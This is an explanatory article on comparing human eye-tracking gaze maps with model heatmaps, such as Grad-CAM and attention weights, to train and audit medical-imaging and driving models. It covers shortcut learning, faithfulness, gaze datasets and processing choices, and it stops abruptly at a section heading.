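# Using human gaze to train models and to check where they look

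## What gaze records and model heatmaps are

Human gaze data are recordings of where people look while they view an image or a scene, made with a camera-based instrument called an eye tracker. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the systematic recording of eye movements to at least the early 1900s. In radiology, *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a 1978 study by Kundel and Nodine of how doctors examine chest X-rays. Computer models now interpret many of the same images, and their developers have become interested in where experts look.

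Developers and researchers use gaze records to train models and to audit them. A training set normally pairs each image with only a correct answer. In gaze supervision, developers add the gaze record as a second training signal, so that the model learns to give more weight to the regions where people looked. In an audit, researchers take a trained model and compare a heatmap of the regions that seem to matter to its output with a map of where people looked. The resulting score, called gaze agreement, is often taken as a sign that the model relies on the right part of the image. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what each map measures.

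### Eye movements and eye trackers

People move their eyes because only the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. It covers about the central 2 degrees of the visual field, or a patch about two centimetres across on a screen 60 centimetres away. Acuity falls steadily outside it. A reader, as radiologists call the person who interprets an image, therefore has to point the fovea at one place after another to see a whole chest X-ray in fine detail.

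The eyes move in fast jumps called saccades. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* gives a typical rate of about three saccades a second, each lasting 20 to 50 milliseconds, with vision largely suppressed during the jump. Between saccades come fixations, pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds on average, and the viewer takes in useful detail only then. Peripheral vision also matters. Hessels and colleagues cite classic experiments in which figure skaters and slalom skiers suffered more from losing peripheral vision than from losing central vision.

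Researchers define fixations in different ways. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) requires a minimum duration, for example roughly 100 milliseconds. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, a survey of 124 researchers, lists published definitions that differ in kind. One defines a fixation as a period when the eyes stay relatively still. Another defines it as a pause over an informative region, which assumes that whatever a person paused on was informative.

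A scanpath is the ordered sequence of one person's fixations on an image. Scanpaths differ substantially each time someone views an image, as Wu and Wolfe (2019) point out in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, so researchers often pool many of them into a single spatial map, which loses the order of the fixations. Such a map, called a gaze map, has the same dimensions as the image, and its value at each point shows how much people looked there.

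Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for measuring their gaze. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had fixated. Their clicks were better than random, but no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

Most modern trackers film the eye while shining infrared light on it. The light reflects off the cornea, and the tracker calculates gaze direction from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil. To calibrate the tracker, the person first looks at a few targets in known positions, so that the software can convert eye position into a place on the screen. The output is a stream of coordinates, which software groups into fixations and saccades. *From zero to lab*, a guide to equipping a psychology laboratory, recommends at least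 200 samples a second and gives typical accuracy as 0.5 to 1 degree.

Half a degree is about five millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Trackers worn as glasses can be much less accurate. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, report offsets of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees in a study of eye contact between people sitting about 1.5 metres apart. The researchers could tell that a participant was looking at the partner's face, but not whether the participant was looking at the eyes or the mouth, so they counted any look at the face.

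An eye tracker measures the direction of the eyes over time, within some error. Researchers infer attention from that direction. Hessels and colleagues accept fixation location as an approximation of where attention is, though not in all circumstances.

### Image classifiers and vision-language models

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each item on a fixed list, such as 14 chest conditions. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter detects a pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, while those in late layers respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects. The end of the network converts the last feature maps into scores.

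A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question, and generates a text reply one word or part of a word at a time. It doesn't need a fixed list of answers. Some of these models are general-purpose, and others are trained on medical data. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates both kinds, including the medical models MedGemma and MedVLM-R1.

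With a classifier, a researcher can use a heatmap to ask which regions raised the score for one condition. A vision-language model's answer may run to several sentences, so the researcher has to choose which word or phrase the heatmap should explain. Each word also depends on the question and the words before it, as well as on the image.

### Attention weights

Most current vision-language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. The model cuts the image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of text, as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

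Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a large number when the two match well. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers in a workable range, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. If a word in the question has a weight of 0.7 on one patch and 0.1 on each of three others, the next stage receives their four values mixed in those proportions.

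Those proportions are the attention weights. Drawing them over the image produces a heatmap with no further calculation, which is a large part of their appeal. But a transformer performs this operation many times, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers. BERT, a fairly small language model, has 144 heads. Making a single heatmap therefore requires selecting heads or averaging them. Each weight describes one intermediate step of the computation, and researchers dispute how far such weights explain the final output.

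### Grad-CAM

An attribution map starts from the other end. Researchers compute it after training, for one particular output, and it assigns each region of the image a contribution to that output. The example that recurs most often in work on gaze is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). For a convolutional network it takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose the output to explain, say the score for "cat".
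2. Take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and calculate, for every position in each, how much the score would change if the number there rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together position by position, set negative totals to zero, and stretch the grid over the image.

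The weight of the k-th feature map, Aᵏ, is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where y is the score and Z is the number of positions in the map. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Because the calculation begins from a chosen output, one image can have several maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to a model that answers questions about pictures and asked it the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

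Two properties of the method affect any comparison with gaze. It sets negative totals to zero, which removes regions that counted against the answer, although an expert may well have inspected them. The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps were 14 by 14 grids, so on an X-ray showing 35 centimetres of chest, each cell would span 2.5 centimetres.

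### A shortcut: the chest drain

A model can give correct answers by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but isn't evidence for it. One of the best-documented cases concerns pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on X-rays. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" come from patients already being treated, so a model can score well on them by detecting the tube.

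Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for the presence of a drain, and 80% had one. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse on untreated cases, which are more important to detect because they can be fatal, while treated cases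 are usually benign.

This gap is good evidence of a shortcut, but not proof. Nobody removed a drain from an image to see whether the score fell, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noted that the images with drains had high-quality labels, which could account for some of the difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence by changing the data. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women, whose X-rays also differ in how often they show drains. In CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, the performance gap between the sexes was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains (p > 0.1).

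The problem still affects evaluations. Because ChestX-ray14 includes positive labels on images taken after treatment, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a radiologist and a model both report a pneumothorax on an X-ray that also shows a drain. An eye tracker can show where the radiologist looked, and a calculation such as Grad-CAM can show where the model's heatmap is bright. To find out what the model's output depended on, someone has to run an intervention test, which means changing part of the image, for instance by painting out the drain, and measuring how the output changes.

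The answers can easily differ. A drain often ends close to the trapped air. The radiologist may fixate the edge of the collapsed lung, and a heatmap with cells 2.5 centimetres wide may highlight the same area. Gaze agreement would then be high, even though the model's score might fall sharply if the drain were removed.

Low agreement is no more conclusive. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a heatmap method for vision-language models, describes correct answers for which the map marked the surface and lines of a sports court while people had attended to the players. A court's markings can be perfectly good evidence. (That the model used them is itself a conclusion drawn from the heatmap.)

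### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A heatmap is faithful if its bright regions are the ones the output depended on. An explanation can have either property without the other.

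They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also exclude answers supplied by people, because these reflect what people think the model should do. Their argument concerns language models but also applies to gaze. A gaze map records human behaviour, so by their reasoning a match with it shows only that the heatmap is plausible. A faithful heatmap would also match if the model relied on the same evidence as the expert,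 but the score alone cannot separate that case from an unfaithful heatmap that happens to highlight the right place.

Faithfulness has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that can be tested by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the regions the heatmap marks as important should change the model's output, and erasing the other regions should not. They don't expect any method to pass in every case, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

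Grad-CAM's original evaluation gives some idea of how closely heatmaps match the regions that affect a classifier's score. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The rival methods' correlations were lower, between 0.168 and 0.220, but even with Grad-CAM's correlation, many bright regions could have hardly affected the score.

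Even so, the maps can expose a shortcut. The same team trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping its size the same. Accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%, as expected if the classifier had been relying on gender cues.

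## Recording expert gaze and turning it into maps

Researchers make a gaze map by giving people a task, calibrating the tracker, grouping its output into fixations, discarding bad recordings, smoothing what is left, putting it on a common scale and often combining data from several people. Each step involves choices, so two gaze maps of the same image can differ for reasons that have little to do with where people looked.

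### The main collections

Two public collections recur in work on chest X-rays. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, recorded one radiologist reading 1,083 images. Later papers call this collection EGD. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, recorded five radiologists reading 2,616 images. Both teams took their images from MIMIC-CXR, a large public archive, and recorded the spoken reports along with the gaze, time-stamping each word. Two other datasets reuse these recordings without adding new ones. MIMIC-Eye joins both collections to other MIMIC hospital data. For *GazeSearch*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues filtered the fixations in EGD and REFLACX to keep those that seemed to belong to one finding.

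*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of five radiologists and three residents (doctors training in radiology) who each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times. Its aim is to train X-ray models, but researchers can also use the repeated readings to measure how much readers differ. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) recorded 13 readers looking for tumours in PET/CT scans, which combine a map of each tissue's sugar uptake with a CT scan of the anatomy.

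For driving data, it matters whether the people recorded were actually driving. For DR(eye)VE, described in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017), eight people drove real cars while wearing eye-tracking glasses. For BDD-A, presented in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 45 people watched dashboard videos in a laboratory. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) examines both datasets, along with LBW, whose 28 participants also drove, and MAAD, whose 23 participants watched the DR(eye)VE videos on a monitor.

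COCO-Search18, a standard dataset for visual search, contains the eye movements of people looking for a named kind of object in everyday photographs.

| Collection | People | Images | Task | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGD | 1 radiologist | 1,083 chest X-rays | Dictate a report without knowing the reason for the X-ray | Desktop tracker at the radiologist's usual workplace |
| REFLACX | 5 radiologists | 2,616 chest X-rays | Dictate a free-form report | Desktop tracker, 1,000 Hz, experimenter present |
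| MIMIC-Eye | As in EGD and REFLACX | 3,689 chest X-ray studies | As in EGD and REFLACX | No new recordings |
| GazeSearch | As in EGD and REFLACX | 2,081 chest X-rays | Same readings, filtered for 13 findings | No new recordings |
| GazeRIB | 5 radiologists, 3 residents | 80 chest X-rays, up to 9 readings each | Grade lung disease, with or without AI output on screen | Desktop tracker, 1,200 Hz |
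| GazeXPErT | 7 specialists, 6 trainees | 346 PET/CT scans, two readers each | Find, select and confirm active lesions | Desktop tracker, 60 Hz |
| DR(eye)VE | 8 drivers | 74 five-minute videos | Drive on real roads | Glasses, 60 Hz |
| BDD-A | 45 people with driving experience | 1,232 ten-second videos | Watch as an imagined driving instructor | Desktop tracker, 1,000 Hz |
| COCO-Search18 | 10 people | 6,202 photographs | Decide whether one of 18 kinds of object is present | Laboratory eye tracker |

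Some data described as human attention are collected with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. Palazzi and colleagues point out that this is true of SALICON, a well-known collection for photographs. In such studies, people click on places that seem important, or see a blurred image and sharpen one region at a time with the mouse. This is cheap because anyone with a computer can take part. But a click reflects a deliberate choice, and blurring removes much of the peripheral vision that normally guides the next eye movement. People are also poor at marking their own fixations with clicks, as Wu and Wolfe report, so clicks shouldn't be treated as gaze.

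### Task instruction

People look at the same picture differently when they have different goals. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, cites a classic demonstration by Yarbus in which observers moved their eyes over one painting in very different ways depending on whether they had to estimate the ages of the people in it or remember their clothes.

In Zhang's study, ten people searched each photograph for an object, and ten viewed it to memorise it. Zhang also asked Qwen, a vision-language model, to list the places it would examine when searching. On 2,474 photographs that contained the object, the map of Qwen's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with the searchers' gaze maps but only 0.15 with the memorisers' maps. The two groups' maps must therefore have differed a great deal for the same photographs.

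Karargyris and colleagues told their radiologist only that the X-rays came from an emergency department, not why each one was taken. His reports mentioned pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original hospital reports did, while findings visible in the image alone, such as lung opacity, stayed consistent. Knowing the reason for an examination, such as a fever, might also have changed where he looked.

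Readers don't keep their eyes on the target even when given a narrow instruction. Wu and colleagues asked readers to find tumours, and they spent less than 8% of the time looking at them, so most of a gaze map from such a session records the search. Later quality checks won't reveal that a task was unsuitable, because the tracker will have worked correctly.

### Calibration

Eye trackers make two kinds of error. Poor accuracy shifts the recorded gaze away from the true position, often in a consistent direction, while poor precision scatters it. A shift is more dangerous for a gaze map because the map still looks tidy.

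Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had their radiologists look at 13 targets to calibrate the eye tracker. In the main phase, they accepted a calibration only if the average error was below 0.6 degrees and the largest was below 1.5 degrees. At their viewing distance, 0.6 degrees is about seven millimetres on the screen. They recalibrated every 25 images and after every break. An experimenter also watched the live signal for faults, such as the tracker detecting glasses as the cornea.

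Karargyris and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker with nine targets at the start of each session of up to 30 images. Among the images they mixed a few test images showing only a white dot, and they used the gap between the dot and the recorded fixation to measure the size and direction of any shift in the recorded gaze.

The calibration software used for GazeXPErT doesn't report its error, so Wu and colleagues measured it on a practice scan. During the quarter-second before a reader selected a lesion, the gaze was on average 1.18 degrees from the lesion's centre, or about 1.2 centimetres at 60 centimetres from the screen. The scatter between successive samples was 0.31 degrees. Part of the average distance may not be tracker error, since readers were scrolling and didn't need to look at the exact centre of a lesion. In a test set from the main recordings, only 6% of the last gaze points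 before a selection fell on the lesion itself, so a gaze point can miss a small target even when the reader is attending to it.

### Fixation detection

Software next separates fixations from saccades and blinks. For REFLACX, the tracker's software identified saccades using a speed threshold of 35 degrees per second and limits on acceleration and distance. Lowering a speed threshold tends to split long fixations, and raising it tends to merge neighbouring ones.

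The sampling rate limits how well fixations can be detected. A saccade of 20 to 50 milliseconds yields 20 to 50 samples at 1,000 Hz, but only one to three at 60 Hz. If saccades stay in the data, the map gives weight to places that the eye only crossed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that blinks and saccades make up 27% of the data in DR(eye)VE and 18% in MAAD. The ready-made gaze volumes in GazeXPErT don't use fixation detection. Each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, holds a count of the gaze samples that fell on it.

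The software also has to convert a position on the screen into a position on the image. In REFLACX, radiologists could zoom and move the X-ray, so the program logged which part of it was visible at the start of each fixation. If a radiologist moved the X-ray during a fixation, the rest of that fixation was mapped to the wrong place on the image.

Record-keeping errors can also make data unusable. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology*, which reuses EGD, reports that misaligned files and missing image numbers left 1,017 of the 1,083 images usable.

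### Excluding recordings and fixations

Most radiology collections lost little data to failure. REFLACX lacks gaze data for 20 of its 3,052 readings. Kittisut and colleagues dropped 75 of a possible 5,760, because calibration or recording failed or the session ended early. GazeXPErT shrank more, from 65.8 hours to about 49, after Wu and colleagues removed the periods when readers were not looking at the screen.

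Missing data does more harm when it is concentrated in particular situations. Over a quarter of the frames in LBW are missing. Kotseruba and Tsotsos put the loss at 16 to 19% while drivers were speeding up or slowing down, and at 32 to 35% during turns and lane changes, when drivers most need to look around.

To make a map for one finding, a researcher also has to exclude good fixations that relate to other things. Radiologists look for many things at once, and Pham and colleagues calculate that maps from complete readings cover 91% of the lung area on average. The time stamps on the dictated words can help select the relevant fixations. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* tests several time windows around the moment the radiologist names a finding, some of them starting 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds earlier. The window has to be long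 enough to include the look that led to the finding but short enough to leave out looks at other things.

GazeSearch filters more heavily. Pham and colleagues delete all fixations after the last sentence about the finding, then locate the last remaining fixation inside the part of the chest where that finding occurs. Working backwards from there, they merge fixations that lie within two degrees of each other and keep at most seven, including an artificial one at the centre of the image. They then drop early fixations if needed so that at least half of the remaining fixation time falls inside the expected region. Average coverage drops to 44% of the lung area. Because the filter selects for fixations in the expected region, finding them there is weak evidence of how the radiologist searched.

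### Smoothing and normalisation

A fixation is recorded as a single point, but a person sees detail in an area around it, and the tracker may be off by a degree. Researchers therefore usually replace each point with a Gaussian, which is highest at the fixation and falls away smoothly in every direction. Its standard deviation, σ, sets its width. If σ is too small, the map implies more accuracy than the tracker has. If σ is too large, neighbouring structures merge and the map can no longer show which of them the person looked at.

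Each LBW map is a single gaze point smoothed over much of the frame. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained the same program to predict gaze on three collections and measured its error as a divergence that is zero for identical maps. The error was 0.31 on LBW, 1.04 on BDD-A and 1.07 on DR(eye)VE. They attribute the low error on LBW mainly to its broad maps, which don't require precise predictions.

Researchers also choose how to combine the hills. Adding them favours the places a person looked at longest. Palazzi and colleagues instead take the highest value at each pixel over a window of 25 frames, or one second:

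F(x, y) = maxᵢ N((x, y) | pᵢ, Σ)

Here pᵢ is the gaze point at moment i, moved to match the middle frame of the window, and N is the Gaussian. Σ sets its variance to 200, so σ is about 14 pixels. In the resulting map, two brief glances at traffic lights stand out as strongly as a long look at the road ahead.

Normalisation puts the finished maps on a common scale. Palazzi and colleagues scale each map to sum to one, so that each value can be read as the probability of looking at that place. Others scale each map so that its highest value is one. Suppose one person divides their time equally between two places and another between ten. Scaling the maps to sum to one gives each place 0.5 in the first map and 0.1 in the second. Scaling them by their highest value gives each of these places one in both maps, so the values no longer reflect how widely each person spread their gaze.

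### A GazeRIB mask worked by hand

Kittisut and colleagues turn each reading into a mask that darkens the parts of the X-ray the reader did not look at. For each fixation they use its duration τ in milliseconds, the pupil diameter d in millimetres, and the hit proportion h, which is the share of gaze samples that fell inside the image area of the screen. They first limit τ to the range 150 to 300 and d to the range 2.5 to 5. The fixation then gets a weight α and a radius r in pixels, and adds an amount m to every pixel at distance D:

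- α = 0.7 + 0.3h
- r = 50 + τd/10
- m = α × max(0, 1 − D/r)

A fixation of 250 milliseconds with a 3.5-millimetre pupil and a hit proportion of 0.9 has a weight of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 and a radius of 50 + 250 × 3.5/10 = 137.5 pixels. A pixel 55 pixels away is at 0.4 of the radius, so it receives 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.58. Pixels beyond the radius receive nothing.

The contributions of all fixations in the reading are then added at each pixel and capped at one. If a second fixation gave the same pixel 0.5, the total of 1.08 would become 1. The mask is then blurred with two Gaussians. The first has a σ of 10 pixels, and the second has a σ in pixels of three times the reader's average pupil diameter in millimetres for that session, limited to between 10 and 30. With an average diameter of 3.5 millimetres, the two blurs equal a single blur with σ = √(10² + 10.5²) = 14.5 pixels. Finally, the mask is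 rescaled to run from zero to one and multiplied by the X-ray. If the first fixation were the only one near our pixel, and blurring and rescaling changed nothing, the pixel would keep 58% of its brightness.

Some choices in the formulas are debatable. A one-second fixation counts the same as a 300-millisecond one. Pupil size also makes a large difference. For a 250-millisecond fixation, the radius is 112.5 pixels with a 2.5-millimetre pupil and 175 pixels with a 5-millimetre pupil, which makes the area 2.4 times as large. But pupil size varies between people and with screen brightness. To account for this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had each radiologist look at the centre of the screen for 15 seconds and expressed later pupil sizes relative to that baseline.

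### Pooling readers

On the 3,150 readings made without AI help, one reader's mask keeps 20.6% of the image on average. Two readers' masks have a Jaccard index of 0.411, the area both keep divided by the area at least one keeps. Two masks of average size would therefore share about 12% of the image, and each would keep another 8 or 9% alone. Three readers' masks together cover 34.0% of the image, and all eight cover 45.1%.

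Much of this variation occurs within a single person. When Kittisut and colleagues merged up to five readings of an X-ray by the same reader, one reader covered 33.0%, almost as much as three different readers who each read it once. The overlap between readers also rose, to 0.564. A human ceiling calculated from single readings will therefore probably be lower than one calculated from several readings per person.

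An overlap of 0.411 isn't unusually low for radiology. The REFLACX radiologists also drew ellipses around abnormalities. On the same index, their ellipses overlapped by 0.36 to 0.37 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and by 0.75 for an enlarged heart, which has a clear outline.

In the sessions where an AI output appeared beside the X-ray, coverage was only 10.3% per reader and overlap was 0.225. The AI output may have led readers to look at fewer places or to look away from the X-ray. But these sessions always came after the unassisted ones, so readers may have needed less time with images they already knew.

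Averaging over people, as in BDD-A, keeps what many of them looked at and weakens what only one did. Xia and colleagues see this as removing noise, such as glances at trees and buildings. But in radiology, the only reader who looked at a faint nodule may be right. Many collections don't allow pooling at all. EGD has only one reader. In REFLACX, all five radiologists read only 109 of the 2,616 images, in two early phases that produced 285 and 240 usable recordings, according to *Seeing through experts' eyes*. A human ceiling for REFLACX has to be calculated from those 109 images.

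### What driving data leave out

A driver can see about 200 degrees of the scene without moving their head, whereas the cameras in the four collections that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined capture at most 120. A driver about to give way looks through the side window at the other road, which the video doesn't show. The video also leaves out the side and rear-view mirrors. The effect is visible in DR(eye)VE and MAAD, where people on the road and in the laboratory saw the same scenes. When the driver had to give way, on-road gaze peaked at both edges of the frame, while laboratory viewers looked closer to the middle.

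In on-road recordings, the glasses record gaze relative to the driver's head, and software has to transfer it to a camera fixed to the car by matching visual features in the two videos. In DR(eye)VE, the median error of this transfer is within 20 pixels for most videos, on a frame 1,920 pixels wide. But more than 13% of the frames contain outliers, and half of those are off by over 200 pixels. The errors grow at night and when drivers turn their heads, so the data are least reliable at junctions, where gaze would be most informative. Turns and lane changes are also rare, making up no more than 7% of any of the collections.

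Xia and colleagues defend laboratory recording because dangerous moments are too rare to collect on the road and because several people can watch the same moment in a laboratory. They also asked their participants to press a key whenever a learner driver would need a warning. To compare laboratory and on-road recording, the team recorded laboratory gaze for 200 clips from DR(eye)VE and showed 32 people both kinds of map. In 71% of 736 trials, they chose the laboratory map as closer to where a good driver would look. These judges saw only the forward-facing video, so they could not recognise a sensible glance at a mirror or out of a side window.

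## What a fixation shows about the evidence an expert used

People sometimes look straight at something without using it, and sometimes use evidence they never fixated. Researchers have found that radiologists and drivers do both. This can undermine gaze supervision and gaze audits, which rely on people looking at the evidence they use.

### Missed lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small, round spot that may be an early cancer. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, then checked where the clinicians had looked when they missed one. According to Brunyé and colleagues, the team sorted the misses by dwell time (the time spent looking at a place), using a cut-off of 600 milliseconds.

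| Type of error | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | No fixation on the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 ms | about 25% |
| Decision | Gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for more than 600 ms | about 45% |

The clinicians had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. The names of the error types describe mental steps that the recordings don't measure. Kundel's team took a short look to mean that the clinician never picked out the nodule from its background, and a long one to mean that the clinician noticed it and judged it harmless. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that a single time cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The distance limit also extends beyond the fovea,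 which reaches only about 1 degree from the point of gaze, so some of the "fixated" nodules may never have been in sharp vision.

*Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004) tracked the gaze of four radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays containing 33 nodules, and found even fewer search errors. The radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, which was half the time they spent on the nodules they reported. They looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second. In a larger set of 81 nodules read by seven radiologists, missed and detected nodules did not differ significantly on an index of size, contrast and edge sharpness (p = 0.78), so faintness alone does not explain the misses.

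The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors change with the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but made up a fairly small share in a study of lung CT. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, most misses were recognition errors, and search errors hardly occurred. Researchers therefore have to measure how often experts fixate an abnormality without reporting it for each task.

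### The gorilla study

Drew, Võ and Wolfe showed in 2013 that radiologists can look at something very conspicuous without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to find nodules in five chest CTs that averaged ten nodules each. Radiology Today reports that they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, and most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

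The gorilla was easy to see in control conditions. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five slices that contained it and fixated the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. By Kundel's criterion, most of these misses were recognition errors. According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists were searching for small, round, white things, so the gorilla's features did not attract their attention. A gaze map of such a reading could have a bright spot on the gorilla even though the radiologist reported nothing there.

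Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a reader looking for pneumonia knows a nodule is possible. Wu and Wolfe accept this, but they cite a laboratory task in which non-experts missed over 30% of targets they knew they had to find. That task did not include eye tracking.

Psychologists call this kind of miss inattentional blindness, and expertise offers little protection against it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants. The rate was 62% among novices and 56% among experts, a difference compatible with no effect. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that, when it was large, professional analysts missed it more often than novices did. They think this probably reflects skill, since experts filter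 out what is irrelevant to the comparison. If they are right, an expert may take from a fixation only the kind of information the task requires.

### Drivers who look but fail to see

Road-safety researchers use the phrase "look but fail to see" for crashes in which a driver pulls out of a junction into the path of an oncoming vehicle, often a motorcycle. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) recreated this situation in a simulator built around a real car. In the third experiment, 45 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses chose when to cross a road with traffic approaching from both sides. On test trials, the simulation stopped as the driver began to cross, and the driver had to say which vehicles were coming.

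Of the 16 drivers who failed to report a motorcycle, 11 had fixated it. They had looked at it for about as long as they looked at a motorcycle they did report on another trial, though with 11 drivers, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. After their last look at the unreported motorcycle, they made more large head movements (1.55 on average, against 0.64) and took longer to pull out (2.2 seconds, against 1.0) than after their last look at the reported one. Robbins and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it while checking the rest of the junction. If so, a fixation can show that a driver saw the motorcycle, but not that the driver still remembered it when deciding to cross.

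In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate this knowledge directly. They define "attended awareness" as the parts of a scene that a person has attended to recently and is probably still aware of. Annotators watched clips of about ten seconds with a participant's gaze drawn on the video, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the participant was aware of a chosen spot. The team collected 53,983 ratings, rescaled them from zero to one, and trained a model to predict them from the video and the gaze. The model's mean squared error was 0.138, compared with 0.357 for a simpler method that smoothed past gaze points and moved them along with the objects in the video.

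This is weak evidence about what drivers notice. The annotators were guessing from the same gaze the model received, and nobody asked the participants what they had seen. The simple method also did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error can't exceed 0.25, so part of its error may come from a badly scaled output.

Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, had twenty people drive in a virtual-reality simulator and press a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a new vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. The researchers then tested the rule that a driver is aware of an object if their gaze fell on it in the past ten seconds. The rule was right 46.9% of the time, less often than always answering "unaware", which would have been right 53.0% of the time. A trained model that combined the gaze history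 with the positions of all the objects reached 72.3%, so the gaze record was useful, but not when every object the driver had looked at was counted as noticed. Button presses are also an imperfect measure, since a busy driver may notice a pedestrian and not press.

### Evidence used without a fixation

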